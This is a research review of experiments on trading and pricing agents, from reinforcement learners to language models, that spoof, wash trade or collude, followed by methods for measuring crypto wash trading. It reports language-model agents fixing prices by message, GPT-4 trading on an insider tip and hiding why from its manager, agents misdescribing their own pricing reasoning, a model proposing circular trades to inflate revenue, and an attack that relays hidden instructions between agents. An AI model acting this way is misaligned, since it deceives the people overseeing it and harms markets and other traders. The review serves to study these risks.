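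Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, reached a more general result by working out when spoofing is a market maker's most profitable strategy, after allowing for inventory risk, rather than training a particular algorithm. When it is, any algorithm that finds the best strategy will spoof, even though nobody has given it spoofing as an action. They tested the conditions on Nasdaq order book data and found that, for every stock they considered, an algorithm would learn to spoof if the market maker was tolerant enough of inventory risk. An operator might choose that level of tolerance without thinking about manipulation.

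Cartea and colleagues also found that two learning market makers could coordinate their spoofing, for example by taking advantage of each other's false orders. Both results rest on the assumption that other traders respond to false orders as they did in the data. If those traders became more suspicious, spoofing would be less profitable.

### Wash trading in a simulated stock market

Wash trading itself appears in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, July 2026), which simulated a market for one stock over 2,000 trading days, or about eight years. Of the market's 20,000 small investors, 70% tended to buy after the price had risen for several days and sell after it had fallen, and the other 30% traded at random.

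The agent was a single large investor, controlled by a small neural network with 530 adjustable numbers. Each day the network received seven inputs, including recent returns, the agent's holdings and trading volume. Its two outputs set how much to buy and how much to sell, as fractions of a maximum order. An evolutionary search improved the network over 800 generations of 40 candidates each.

Apart from random noise and a pull back towards a fixed fundamental value, the price followed a square-root rule:

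ΔP / P = λ · sgn(D) · √(|D| / V₀)

where ΔP / P is the proportional change in price that day, D the net demand for the stock, sgn(D) its sign (plus for buying, minus for selling), V₀ the normal daily volume, and λ a constant, here 0.008. Net demand equal to a normal day's volume raises the price by 0.8%, and four times as much demand raises it by 1.6%.

The agent could buy and sell on the same day. If it output 0.9 for buying and 0.6 for selling, the overlap of 0.6 counted as a wash trade and the remaining 0.3 as a genuine purchase. The wash trade left the agent's holdings unchanged, but Zhou and colleagues assumed that it would push the price up.

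The agent settled into a four-phase cycle of about 222 days. It bought heavily for about 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38, gradually sold its shares over 130, and then paused for about 28 while the price returned towards normal. It completed 8–11 of these cycles. Its mean return over the whole period was 36.7%, or only about 4% a year, but simpler strategies did much worse. An investor who kept buying and never sold lost 33.4%, because the price always drifted back down.

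This looks like a profit-seeking agent that discovered wash trading. However, Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained agent in markets with one feature switched off:

| Simulated market | Mean return | Mean number of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| All features on | 36.7% ± 3.6 | 9 |
| Wash trades have no effect on the price | 39.7% ± 4.4 | 7.7 |
| No limit on daily price changes | 37.6% ± 3.6 | 8.7 |
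| Small investors react fully while the agent sells | 37.1% ± 5.5 | 8.8 |

The agent made slightly more money when its wash trades had no effect on the price. The difference of three percentage points is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't establish that wash trading hurt the agent, but the agent's profit clearly did not depend on wash trading.

Zhou and colleagues did not retrain the agent for this test, so it could keep buying and selling simultaneously even though this no longer achieved anything. The test therefore cannot show whether an agent trained in such a market would wash trade at all.

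The agent may also have discovered little. Its two outputs could never reach exactly zero, so it had to wash trade at least a little every day. An untrained network of this type will often produce mid-range values for both outputs, and so wash trade heavily from the start. The model, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, has no trading fee to discourage this. Training did affect the timing, since the agent concentrated its wash trades in one phase of the cycle, but learning when to wash trade is a much smaller discovery than working out that trades between two accounts could be profitable.

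Zhou and colleagues describe the reward as the agent's final portfolio return, but their supplement also mentions a bonus for completing cycles. When they trained an agent without the bonus, it still went through 6–11 cycles and made a higher realised profit, so the bonus does not explain the cycles.

The square-root rule for price impact probably causes the cycles. The small investors' coordinated demand was only about 1/140 of the agent's, and the cycles continue without these investors in a simplified version of the model. That version no longer produces self-sustaining cycles if price impact is proportional to demand. Zhou and colleagues attribute the cycles to herding in one passage, which does not fit their own calculations.

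The agent's goal had nothing to do with volume, which is typical of the fourth degree on the scale of instruction. But the simulated market rewarded wash trades with a higher price, much as an exchange might reward them with a rebate. Whether wash trades raise prices in real markets depends on how other traders respond to the extra volume.

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) train a "manipulator", intended as a rough stand-in for front-running and wash trading, that earns a bonus each time it changes its position in a cryptocurrency. The prices are historical and do not react to its trades. If the agent trades in and out frequently, it does so because of the bonus, not because it has discovered manipulation. Its trades are also not wash trades in the strict sense, because each one changes its exposure to the market.

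A more convincing experiment would give a learner two accounts on an order book with ordinary fees and let the other traders decide how to respond to volume. Researchers could train the learner once with a rebate and once without. If it traded between its accounts only when the rebate exceeded the fees, it would have found wash trading through the incentive, with much less help from the experiment's design.

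### Influencing other traders through a language model

A manipulator can also influence other traders through what they read. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement learner control over social media posts as well as trades. The learner chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). A version of Llama 3.2, Meta's language model, then wrote a post about the stock with that sentiment. Another program read the posts and traded on its estimate of their overall sentiment. The learner's only reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what its actions meant.

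Byrd tested a learning trader on recorded orders for eight stocks and one exchange-traded fund. The learner made about $530 a day on average when it could only trade, and about $800 when it could also post. Byrd concludes that it learned to use its posts to move another program's trades in its favor.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. For most of the stocks, daily profits varied by well over $1,000 either way, and Byrd measured the gain on the same data used to train the learner. The other program's average loss rose only from about $17 to $20 a day, so very little of the extra profit came directly from it. That program also never learned to distrust the posts, as a human trader might. The language model did not decide to manipulate, because it only wrote posts to match the learner's number.

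### Cooperation without communication

Agents with different owners would have to cooperate to run a wash trading ring, and learning traders can cooperate without exchanging messages. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several Q-learning programs had private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on this information, the price soon reflects it and their profits shrink, so a cartel would trade more cautiously and earn more. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

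*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper by Goldstein for a European Central Bank forum, explains how trading programs can come to collude. When there is little random trading, the programs learn that an aggressive trade will push the price past a threshold and provoke aggressive trading from the others, making it unprofitable in the long run. When there is a lot of random trading, a few unlucky losses can lead them to give up on aggressive strategies, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Collusion largely disappears at intermediate levels of random trading.

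This kind of collusion shows that separate learners can settle on a mutually profitable pattern, but they do so by trading less, while a wash trading ring has to trade more.

The same researchers have since studied programs that plan ahead, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) described this work for a wider audience in October. Simple Q-learning only reacts to past results, while these programs also anticipate how their trades will affect later opportunities. According to Goldstein, when the asset's value rose, they pushed the price even higher, then gradually sold to investors who buy because a price is rising. They did this together, again without communicating.

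Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, notes that such cooperation is fragile in theory. Once the price is far too high, a program may be better off abandoning the plan, and if the price never gets that far, the others have little way to punish a program that deviates. The simulated programs overcame both problems when enough investors followed the trend, as the trend followers do in Mizuta's market.

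The planning programs do not form a ring, because members of a ring have to take opposite sides of a trade. These programs buy together and sell together, so they trade mostly with outsiders. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) describes two learners that do take opposite sides, a market maker and a trader who deals with it. They can keep the price too high without communicating, because a higher price increases the combined value of what they hold. This shared interest does not by itself give them a reason to pass the same asset back and forth.

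### What carries over to language-model agents

Zhou and colleagues needed 32,000 evaluations, each covering 2,000 simulated days, to train their agent. A language-model agent might come up with a circular trade on its first day, without having observed its own price impact, because its training data probably covered wash trading, rebates and airdrops. But that data probably also covered the laws against wash trading, and the model's developer may have trained it not to break the law. So the main uncertainty is whether the agent would use a method described in its training data.

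The experiments are therefore better evidence about markets than about language models. They identify conditions that make manipulation profitable, such as having many trend followers in the market, and any agent that pursues only profit has an incentive to exploit those conditions. They cannot show how often a language model would do so, because its behaviour also depends on its earlier training, the wording of its instructions and the text it reads while trading.

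Q-learning programs and language models can behave quite differently when given the same problem. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had both act as investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models understood the structure of the problem better, but their beliefs differed, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language model setting prices against a Q-learning program kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept changing its price, and the language model eventually lowered its own. A wash trading ring might therefore be harder to sustain among a mix of agents than among copies of one program.

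Goldstein is more confident that laboratory results apply to real markets, because AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". This may be true of a Q-learning program, but a simulated market can still differ from a real one in whether manipulation is profitable, as Zhou and colleagues' assumption about wash trades illustrates. A language model might also recognise from its input that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

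The results would apply more directly if a firm further trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with trading profit as the reward. If the training simulator paid rebates for volume, charged no fees and let the model trade between its own accounts, the model could learn to wash trade even though nobody at the firm had intended this.

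## Language-model agents given only a profit goal

Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated traders and companies, often telling them little more than to make money. Many of these models fixed prices. In one simulated economy, two rival companies run by language models sold goods back and forth at inflated prices without anyone suggesting it. No published experiment seems to have given such agents several wallets and a reward for trading volume.

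### Price fixing in a simulated auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction in which three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models, traded for eight rounds. In each round, the agents submitted prices without seeing each other's. The auction then paired buyers with sellers, and each pair traded halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. With a bid of $93 and an ask of $50, the price would be $71.50. If the seller asked $70 instead, the price would be $81.50, so sellers could gain by asking for more as long as no other seller undercut them.

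The prompt gave each agent a single goal, to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session". The agents could also message each other through a channel described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp. The prompt included instructions for sending messages but no suggested reason to send them, and agents could stay silent.

All 13 models used the channel to fix prices. Sellers agreed on minimum asks, and some took turns getting the best trades. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored each game out of 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for xAI's Grok 3 Beta to 75% for xAI's Grok 4. It was 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

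These percentages are rough because they rest on the judgment of one model, o3, which was also one of the models being judged. The messages are stronger evidence. For example, one seller proposed that "each of us asks $102 this round to lift clearing price".

The wording of the prompt may have made collusion more likely. It told each agent that "your function is solely as an execution algorithm", and that a separate system handled risk checks, which were "outside the scope of your operational mandate". This could imply that following the law was someone else's responsibility. The experiment had no comparison group without this wording, so the size of its effect is unknown. The experiment also did not test an explicit rule against coordinating prices, which the write-up leaves for future work.

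Ren and colleagues summarise another auction experiment, in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

None of this is wash trading. The auction didn't pay anyone for volume, and the sellers had no reason to buy back what they had sold. But some agents arranged trades in advance with the other side. In games where sellers couldn't message other sellers, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer agreed on an ask of 40 and a bid of 64, which gave a price of 52, and repeated the arrangement six times. CME Group treats prearrangement as one sign that a wash trade was intentional. These two agents had already found each other and agreed on a price, so if the market had let them swap roles and paid them a rebate, they would only have needed to reverse the trade.

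### High prices without any messages

Language models can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated two companies that sold similar products. A separate GPT-4 agent set each company's price for 300 periods. Each agent received both companies' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was also a program.

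If each company chose its most profitable price given the other's, prices would settle at what economists call the competitive level. Both companies earn more if they both charge more than this, but each then has an incentive to undercut the other.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts by running the simulation 21 times with each. In both, the agent's top priority was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". The first prompt also included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second included encouragement to try risky or aggressive options and a statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

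Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were substantially higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would have charged, and total profits came close to the maximum possible. An operator could easily write either prompt without thinking about collusion. The results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

The agents tended to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own over several periods, which made undercutting less attractive. To test whether concern about price wars affected the agents' decisions, Fish and colleagues copied sentences about avoiding a price war from some agents' notes into others'. In 3,024 such tests, prices rose on average by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so an agent's notes can influence what it does later. In wash trading, an agent might record that a circular trade earned a reward, and that note could influence its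 later trades.

An operator may not be able to detect collusion by reading an agent's reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three companies. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate but inaccurately described how it arrived at its prices. The model that described this process most accurately still kept prices above the competitive level.

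Other simulations have produced similar results. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes one by Veras Neves and Bussmann, in which two companies run by language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of identical agents that took future profits into account raised prices by 22% when running on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% when running on a more recent closed-source model. Pairs of different agents colluded less.

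These experiments are less informative about rings than the auction is. An agent can keep its own price high and wait to see whether its competitor follows, but a circular trade works only if another agent takes the opposite side at the right price and time. That is harder to achieve without messages, unless one agent controls both wallets.

### Traders that follow instructions at a loss

In other experiments, language models behaved more like ordinary investors. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested them in a type of simulated market where human traders are known to create price bubbles. The models priced the asset close to its fundamental value, with only a slight tendency towards bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's do.

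Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, got less orderly results from a similar design. They tested 14 models, usually with 20 copies of one model in a market, and told each agent to maximise its own earnings. An agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares and traded for 20 periods. Each period, a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average, while cash earned 5% interest. A share was therefore worth

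0.7 / 0.05 = 14

because 14 units of cash would earn 0.7 in interest. To keep this value constant, the experiment bought back every share at a fixed price at the end.

Despite this simple benchmark, the agents tended to sell shares that had risen and keep those that had fallen, and they expected recent price trends to continue. Some markets had bubbles, in which agents wrote that they were chasing momentum. Ouyang and Sui could make the bubbles larger or smaller by changing the prompt. They also found that trading volume was higher when the agents disagreed more about future prices. Volume arises the same way in an honest market, where people trade because they value the asset differently.

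Neither study reports wash trading, but this is weak evidence that the models would avoid it. The agents had no second account and got nothing for extra volume, so a wash trade would have been pointless.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, asked more directly whether language models try to maximise profit. In a simulated market with an order book, each agent's prompt gave it a trading style. One prompt read "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies", and others described value investors and market makers. The agents kept to their styles even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models do not inherently maximise profit but aim to follow their instructions accurately.

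This obedience could make wash trading either less or more likely. An agent told to act as a value investor will probably not look for a rebate to exploit, though a pure profit-maximiser might. But if the operator sets a volume target, an obedient agent may keep making circular trades after fees exceed any reward, whereas a profit-maximiser would stop. The break-even formula for a round trip therefore predicts the behaviour of profit-seeking agents better than that of obedient ones.

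Prohibitions can also have unwanted effects. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and close to the cost of production, which hurt the companies the agents worked for. An agent forbidden to make wash trades might likewise avoid legitimate market making because it looks similar. When Nandi and colleagues reminded Claude Haiku 5.5 about conduct, the model completed about a fifth less two-sided trading, with no detectable reduction in its already rare self-trades.

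Models may also disobey a prohibition under pressure. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure to perform, received an illegal insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. The strongest instruction not to trade illegally made such trades rare but did not eliminate them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

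A model may recognise an explicit request for manipulation and refuse it. When Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to devise a spoofing strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds. A volume target or a profit goal gives a model less reason to refuse, so it may be more dangerous than an explicit request.

Operators also instruct their agents through settings, and agents respond to what the software shows them. In the real-money tournament that Barton and colleagues describe, users could set how actively their agent traded on a scale from 1 to 5. A high setting is close to a volume target, although the user may only want the agent to be alert. For a later group of agents from the same developer, the software displayed the three assets that had gained the most. Agents chose assets just inside this list 1.75 times as often as those just outside it, and Barton and colleagues conclude that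 the display caused the difference. An exchange that shows agents points or volume rankings might influence them in the same way.

### Rival companies that traded in a circle

The closest known case of agents forming a ring without being told to comes from *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of the coffee trade. Its economy had two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a language-model agent. Over 90 simulated days, the agents produced and sold coffee, paid invoices and sent each other messages. Any company could trade with any other. In the main experiment, each agent's goal was to maximise its own company's net income.

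Sugiura and colleagues, who work at the AI company Sakana AI and an accounting firm in the KPMG network, also tested how agents behave under pressure to meet targets. They gave both roasters the same revenue target, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run the first, and varied the model that ran the second. Astra proposed that the two companies sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. When Astra ran both roasters, they made circular trades in all three runs.

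Suppose two coffee roasters each have coffee that cost $500 to make and would normally sell for $800. Each sells its coffee to the other for $2,000. The payments cancel out, and each roaster has the same amount of coffee as before, but each has recorded $2,000 of revenue and $1,500 of profit.

The main experiment had a safeguard against such profits. At the end of a run, it reduced the value of unsold coffee to the recent market price if that was below what the company had paid. In the example, each roaster's new coffee would fall in value from $2,000 to $800, so $1,200 of the $1,500 profit would disappear, but the revenue would stay in the accounts. The market price excluded trades between companies that had sold to each other, so they could not raise it through those trades.

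Two copies of Astra also traded in a circle when their target was net income rather than revenue, if Sugiura and colleagues removed this revaluation. This result is more important because agents with a net-income target are told only to make a profit, while a revenue target is a second-degree instruction, since a company's revenue is its sales volume in dollars. They did so because the accounting rules turned circular trades into profit, which makes this an example of the third degree.

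The agents also chose to make these trades. Astra had ordinary ways to earn money, and in the main experiment it earned the second-highest net income of the eight models tested. It knew who its counterparty was and explained the purpose of the trades in its proposal. The second agent then had to agree. A copy of Astra accepted every time and Sonnet never did, so whether a ring forms may depend heavily on which models are paired.

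The roasters inflated their own accounts, whereas wash trading on a crypto exchange inflates the market's published volume. The ring also had only two members, and there were few runs. The models may have recognised that the companies were fictional and taken the rules less seriously than they would with real money. However, circular trades are harder in the coffee economy than in crypto because deliveries take a day, the coffee spoils, and an agent needs another company's consent. A crypto agent with two wallets could make such trades by itself in seconds.

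A model can refuse a circular trade only if it identifies the trade as circular. Despite its refusals, Sonnet traded with itself by accident in the order-book simulation by Nandi and colleagues. After they added a program that blocked self-trades, it still submitted 16 orders that would have matched its own.

### Agents with manipulative roles

In *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), Li, Su and colleagues put ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a simulated crypto exchange where they could trade, launch tokens, run pools and send messages. The agents wrote 6,037 messages over eight runs of 72 cycles each. The experiment does not test wash trading, though it might seem the closest to a market full of wash traders.

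Li and colleagues wrote manipulative roles into the prompts. They told the "whale", a very wealthy trader, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan when to sell. The promoter's role was to buy early, stir up enthusiasm and sell before the whale. They prompted three small investors to trust confident claims and follow price rises.

The agents carried out this plan. In one run, the whale launched a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter to create "community momentum". The promoter publicly claimed that the price could rise three to five times, and a small investor bought. The whale's holding eventually fell to zero, apparently because it sold. The prompts had described this sequence and given MOON as an example name, but the agents chose the wording, the timing and the individual trades.

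In four of the eight runs, a program used a language model to check each financial request before it reached the exchange. The model labelled 745 of 5,435 requests, or about 14%, as possible wash trades. It had only limited information about the other agents, and Li and colleagues caution that the labels do not establish what happened. Their criteria for wash trading require repeated round trips between linked accounts, and they report no episode that met them. The 745 requests therefore cannot be used to estimate how often Haiku wash trades.

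The setup may also have encouraged pointless trades, because every agent had to make at least one financial request per cycle. Agents could meet this requirement harmlessly by collecting any fees they had earned. In the two monitored runs with falling prices, fee collection grew to 72% and 61% of requests towards the end. This suggests that agents required to act may choose a harmless way to comply if they have one, although Li and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this.

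Li and colleagues say their study does not test "whether an unprompted model independently invents the tactic". It shows that a model will play a manipulative role that someone has written for it, which belongs to the first degree of instruction. A useful follow-up would run the same market with ordinary roles and compare how many requests the program labels as suspicious.

### The search for a live case

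There is no confirmed case of language-model agents wash trading in a live market without being told to. The nearest candidate is degenpepe7's complaint about suspicious transactions among agents on the Virtuals platform, which rewarded revenue. But the complaint gives no information about what the builders had told their agents, or whether the builders controlled the buyers.

Blockchain records alone cannot show whether an agent formed a wash trading ring without being told to. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of crypto investment agents, found four projects with public blockchain addresses, but even for these it was impossible to verify whether the agent carried out its trades or a person had to approve them. The records show "what an agent did, but not who or what initiated the action". To confirm that an agent acted unasked, an investigator would need at least the operator's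 prompts and settings, and the agent's own logs.

The instruction could also come from someone other than the operator. Mao and colleagues describe an attack in which one compromised agent sends messages with hidden instructions, and the agents that receive them pass the instructions on. A ring that started this way might look spontaneous to every operator involved, even though an attacker had ordered it.

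Barton and colleagues have published the largest record of language-model agents trading with real money. They report no wash trading, but their tournament was a poor place to look for it. A round trip cost about 4.6% in fees, so circular trades would have quickly used up an agent's money. Most agents in the later group traded with imaginary money at live prices, and their orders could not match each other because they never reached the exchange.

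Ren and colleagues find that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market and that none records coordination between agents from different firms. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence about how common such rings are.

### The studies by degree of instruction

The table shows where these studies fall on the four-step scale of instruction. A profit goal counts as the third step if circular trades are profitable, and as the fourth if they aren't.

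| Study | What the agents were told | Did circular trades pay? | Circular trades observed | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Play manipulative roles | No volume reward | 745 suspected requests, none confirmed | 1 |
| Sugiura and colleagues, revenue target | Reach a revenue target | Yes, they raised revenue | Yes, if the rival accepted | 2 |
| Sugiura and colleagues, net-income target | Reach a net-income target | Yes, without revaluation | Yes, between two copies of Astra | 3 |
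| Nandi and colleagues | Act as a market maker | No | Accidental self-trades | 4 |
| *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* | Maximise profit | No | None reported, but some prearranged trades | 4 |
| Fish and colleagues; Lee and Park; *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*; Stanford Computational Antitrust Project | Set prices for a company | No | Not possible, as agents only set prices | 4 |
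| Henning and colleagues; Ouyang and Sui | Trade an asset of known value | No | None reported | 4 |
| Lopez-Lira | Follow a trading style | No | None reported | 4 |
| Barton and colleagues | Follow users' strategies and settings | Not in the tournament, because of high fees | None reported | Mostly 4 |
| degenpepe7 | Unknown | Yes, through payments for revenue | Suspected | Unknown |

The third degree, which matters most for rings that nobody ordered, has only one entry. Researchers could help fill this gap by using a language model in the test proposed earlier for learning traders, which has two accounts and a rebate that only sometimes exceeds the fees. They could also vary whether the prompt mentions the rebate or leaves the agent to find it in the exchange's rules. If the agent made circular trades even at a loss, they would need an explanation other than the rebate, such as accidental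 matches or a habit of treating volume as success.

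## How much wash trading crypto exchanges carry

People were wash trading crypto on a large scale long before language models could trade. Estimates of its share of trading volume range from 1.4% on an early bitcoin exchange to 94.5% on LooksRare, an NFT marketplace that paid users for the volume they traded.

Wash trading is hard to measure because conventional crypto exchanges publish the time, price and size of each trade but not who made it. Outsiders can't check whether the same owner was on both sides, so researchers look for trade sizes that real customers would be unlikely to choose.

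### Three tests of trade sizes

Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, applied three such tests to about 448 million trades in four major cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges, from July to November 2019. They used the three exchanges licensed by New York State's financial regulator (Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini) as a "regulated" benchmark. They divided the other 26 into 10 with a lot of web traffic, including Binance, and 16 with less.

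One test uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that start with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% start with 1 and under 5% with 9. The law tends to hold for quantities that grow by percentages. Such a quantity has to double to get from 1 to 2, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 9 to 10, so it spends much longer starting with a 1.

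Now suppose that a program generates fake trades and picks each size at random between 0.1 and 1 bitcoin. Every first digit is then equally likely. To measure how far this is from Benford's law, one can calculate

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is the observed percentage for each digit and E the percentage that Benford's law predicts.

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
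| Benford's law (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Random sizes (%) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 100 |
| (O − E)² / E | 12.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 40.2 |

A total above about 15.5 fails the test at the usual 5% level, so the fake trades clearly fail. Coinbase's bitcoin trades scored 2.7 and passed. Bitcoin trades on Fcoin, an exchange that gave its customers tokens for trading, scored 114.8.

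Cong and colleagues use percentages rather than numbers of trades because, with millions of trades, even a trivial deviation would be statistically significant. But this means the test can miss a lot of fake trading. If half of an exchange's trades came from the program in the example and the other half followed Benford's law exactly, the exchange would score only about 10 and pass. It would fail only if fake trades made up more than about 62% of the total. In the 2019 data, all three regulated exchanges passed for every currency, while two of the ten busier unregulated exchanges and eight of the 16 quieter ones failed for at least one currency.

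Another test relies on people's preference for round numbers. On Bitstamp, 16.4% of bitcoin trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, and 2.5% were for the most common unrounded size in that range. Trades by a program that picks sizes at random would not cluster at round numbers. All the regulated exchanges showed clear clustering at round sizes, but half of the quieter unregulated ones showed none in any currency.

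The remaining test concerns the largest 10% of trades. In many financial markets, the chance that a trade is larger than x falls roughly in line with

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, for example, trades above 10 bitcoin are about 32 times as rare as trades above 1 bitcoin. The regulated exchanges all fell within this range, compared with half of the busier unregulated exchanges and only three of the 16 quieter ones.

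The tests often give different results for the same exchange. Lbank's trades matched Benford's law almost perfectly but did not cluster at round sizes at all, while Bitfinex's bitcoin trades failed the Benford's law test and passed the other two. Cong and colleagues therefore recommend using the tests together. More than half of the unregulated exchanges failed at least half of the tests.

### From odd sizes to a share of volume

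To estimate the amount of wash trading, which none of these tests measures, Cong and colleagues divided each exchange's volume into round trades, such as multiples of 0.01 bitcoin, and unrounded ones. They calculated how much unrounded volume normally accompanies round volume on the regulated exchanges, and counted any unrounded volume above that level on the other exchanges as wash trades.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an honest exchange has $70 of unrounded volume for every $30 of round volume. An exchange that reports $10 million of round volume should have about $23 million of unrounded volume. If it reports $90 million of unrounded volume instead, the extra $67 million is presumably fake, or 67% of its $100 million total.

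By this method, wash trades made up 77.5% of all volume on the 26 unregulated exchanges. The average share was 53.4% on the busier exchanges and about 82% on the quieter ones. When Cong and colleagues allowed for differences between exchanges, such as age and web traffic, the overall average fell from over 70% to about 61%.

These figures are reliable only if honest customers of unregulated exchanges use trading programs about as much as customers of regulated ones. Programs often trade in unrounded sizes for legitimate reasons, such as splitting up a large order. If programs are more common on unregulated exchanges, the method will wrongly count some of their trades as wash trades. As a check, Cong and colleagues used two regulated exchanges to predict the third, and the method classed less than 5% of its volume as wash trades. That is reassuring, but the three exchanges hold the same licence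 and may have similar customers.

The method may also become less reliable as more honest customers trade through agents. A language-model agent might buy a calculated amount such as 0.0173 bitcoin, which would look suspicious, or a round amount such as 0.02, as a person would.

### The Mt. Gox records

The best check on these methods comes from Mt. Gox, by far the largest bitcoin exchange of its time. When it collapsed in 2014, hackers published its internal records, which included an account number for both sides of each trade. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, used these records to count trades in which the same account was both buyer and seller.

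One study found 115,275 self-trades between June 2011 and May 2013, which made up 2.1% of trades and 1.4% of the bitcoin traded. On some days, self-trades made up as much as 60% of volume. These figures are lower bounds because one person could open several accounts, and trades between those accounts don't show up as self-trades.

Aloosh and Li also looked for rings whose members returned to roughly their starting positions within a day, and found only 1,956 further trades. One likely reason is that outsiders could not see account numbers on Mt. Gox, so a wash trader didn't need to involve a third account. On a public blockchain, anyone can spot a wallet that trades with itself, so rings formed to hide wash trading should be more common there.

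Aloosh and Li knew which trades were self-trades, so they could run the indirect tests on those and on the other trades separately. The first-digit test worked well, with a score of 69.7 for self-trades and 7.9 for the rest. The clustering test also worked, but only after they adjusted what counted as a round number to the size of the trade, because bitcoin's price had ranged from about $1 to $400. The test of large trades gave the wrong result, because self-trades had an α within the range expected of honest trading and the other trades did not. Cong and colleagues suggest that this may reflect conditions in bitcoin's early years, when wash trades were mostly small and prices were volatile.

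The leak therefore supports two of the three tests, though under favourable conditions, because outside researchers only have real and fake trades mixed together. Mt. Gox's self-trades were 2.1% of the total, which would have been far too few to make the whole exchange fail the first-digit test. The records also don't confirm the 77.5% figure, which comes from a separate calculation about different exchanges.

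### What an exchange gains from fake volume

Exchanges themselves probably did much of the wash trading in 2019. If customers were responsible, exchanges with higher fees should have less of it, but Cong and colleagues found no systematic relationship between fees and wash trading. An exchange that trades with itself pays the fees to itself, so the break-even formula for a round trip hardly constrains it.

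Wash trading brings an exchange attention. CoinMarketCap, which many traders used to find an exchange, ranked exchanges almost entirely by reported volume at the time. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange could climb more than 25 places if 70% of its volume was fake. New exchanges had the most to gain, and wash trades made up about 81% of volume at unregulated exchanges less than five years old, compared with 48% at older ones. CoinMarketCap and other ranking sites have since added criteria that are harder to fake.

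Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti (2025), in *Trading Volume Manipulation and Competition Among Centralized Crypto Exchanges*, find that exchanges inflate volume more when they face more competition. Exchanges that inflate volume benefit in the short run but suffer later, as their reputation declines. *Competition and Product Quality* (2021), an earlier draft of this study, reports that when an exchange's measures of fake trading rose by one standard deviation, its estimated revenue from genuine trades was 0.4–0.5 standard deviations higher over three months, but 0.2–0.3 lower over twelve.

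The draft also provides some of the better evidence that regulation reduces fake trading. After China banned crypto exchanges in 2017, many moved abroad, and those that moved to places with stricter rules substantially reduced their fake trading.

The delayed penalty may not deter an agent much. Unlike an exchange, an agent with a new wallet has no reputation to lose, and its operator may judge it on short-term results.

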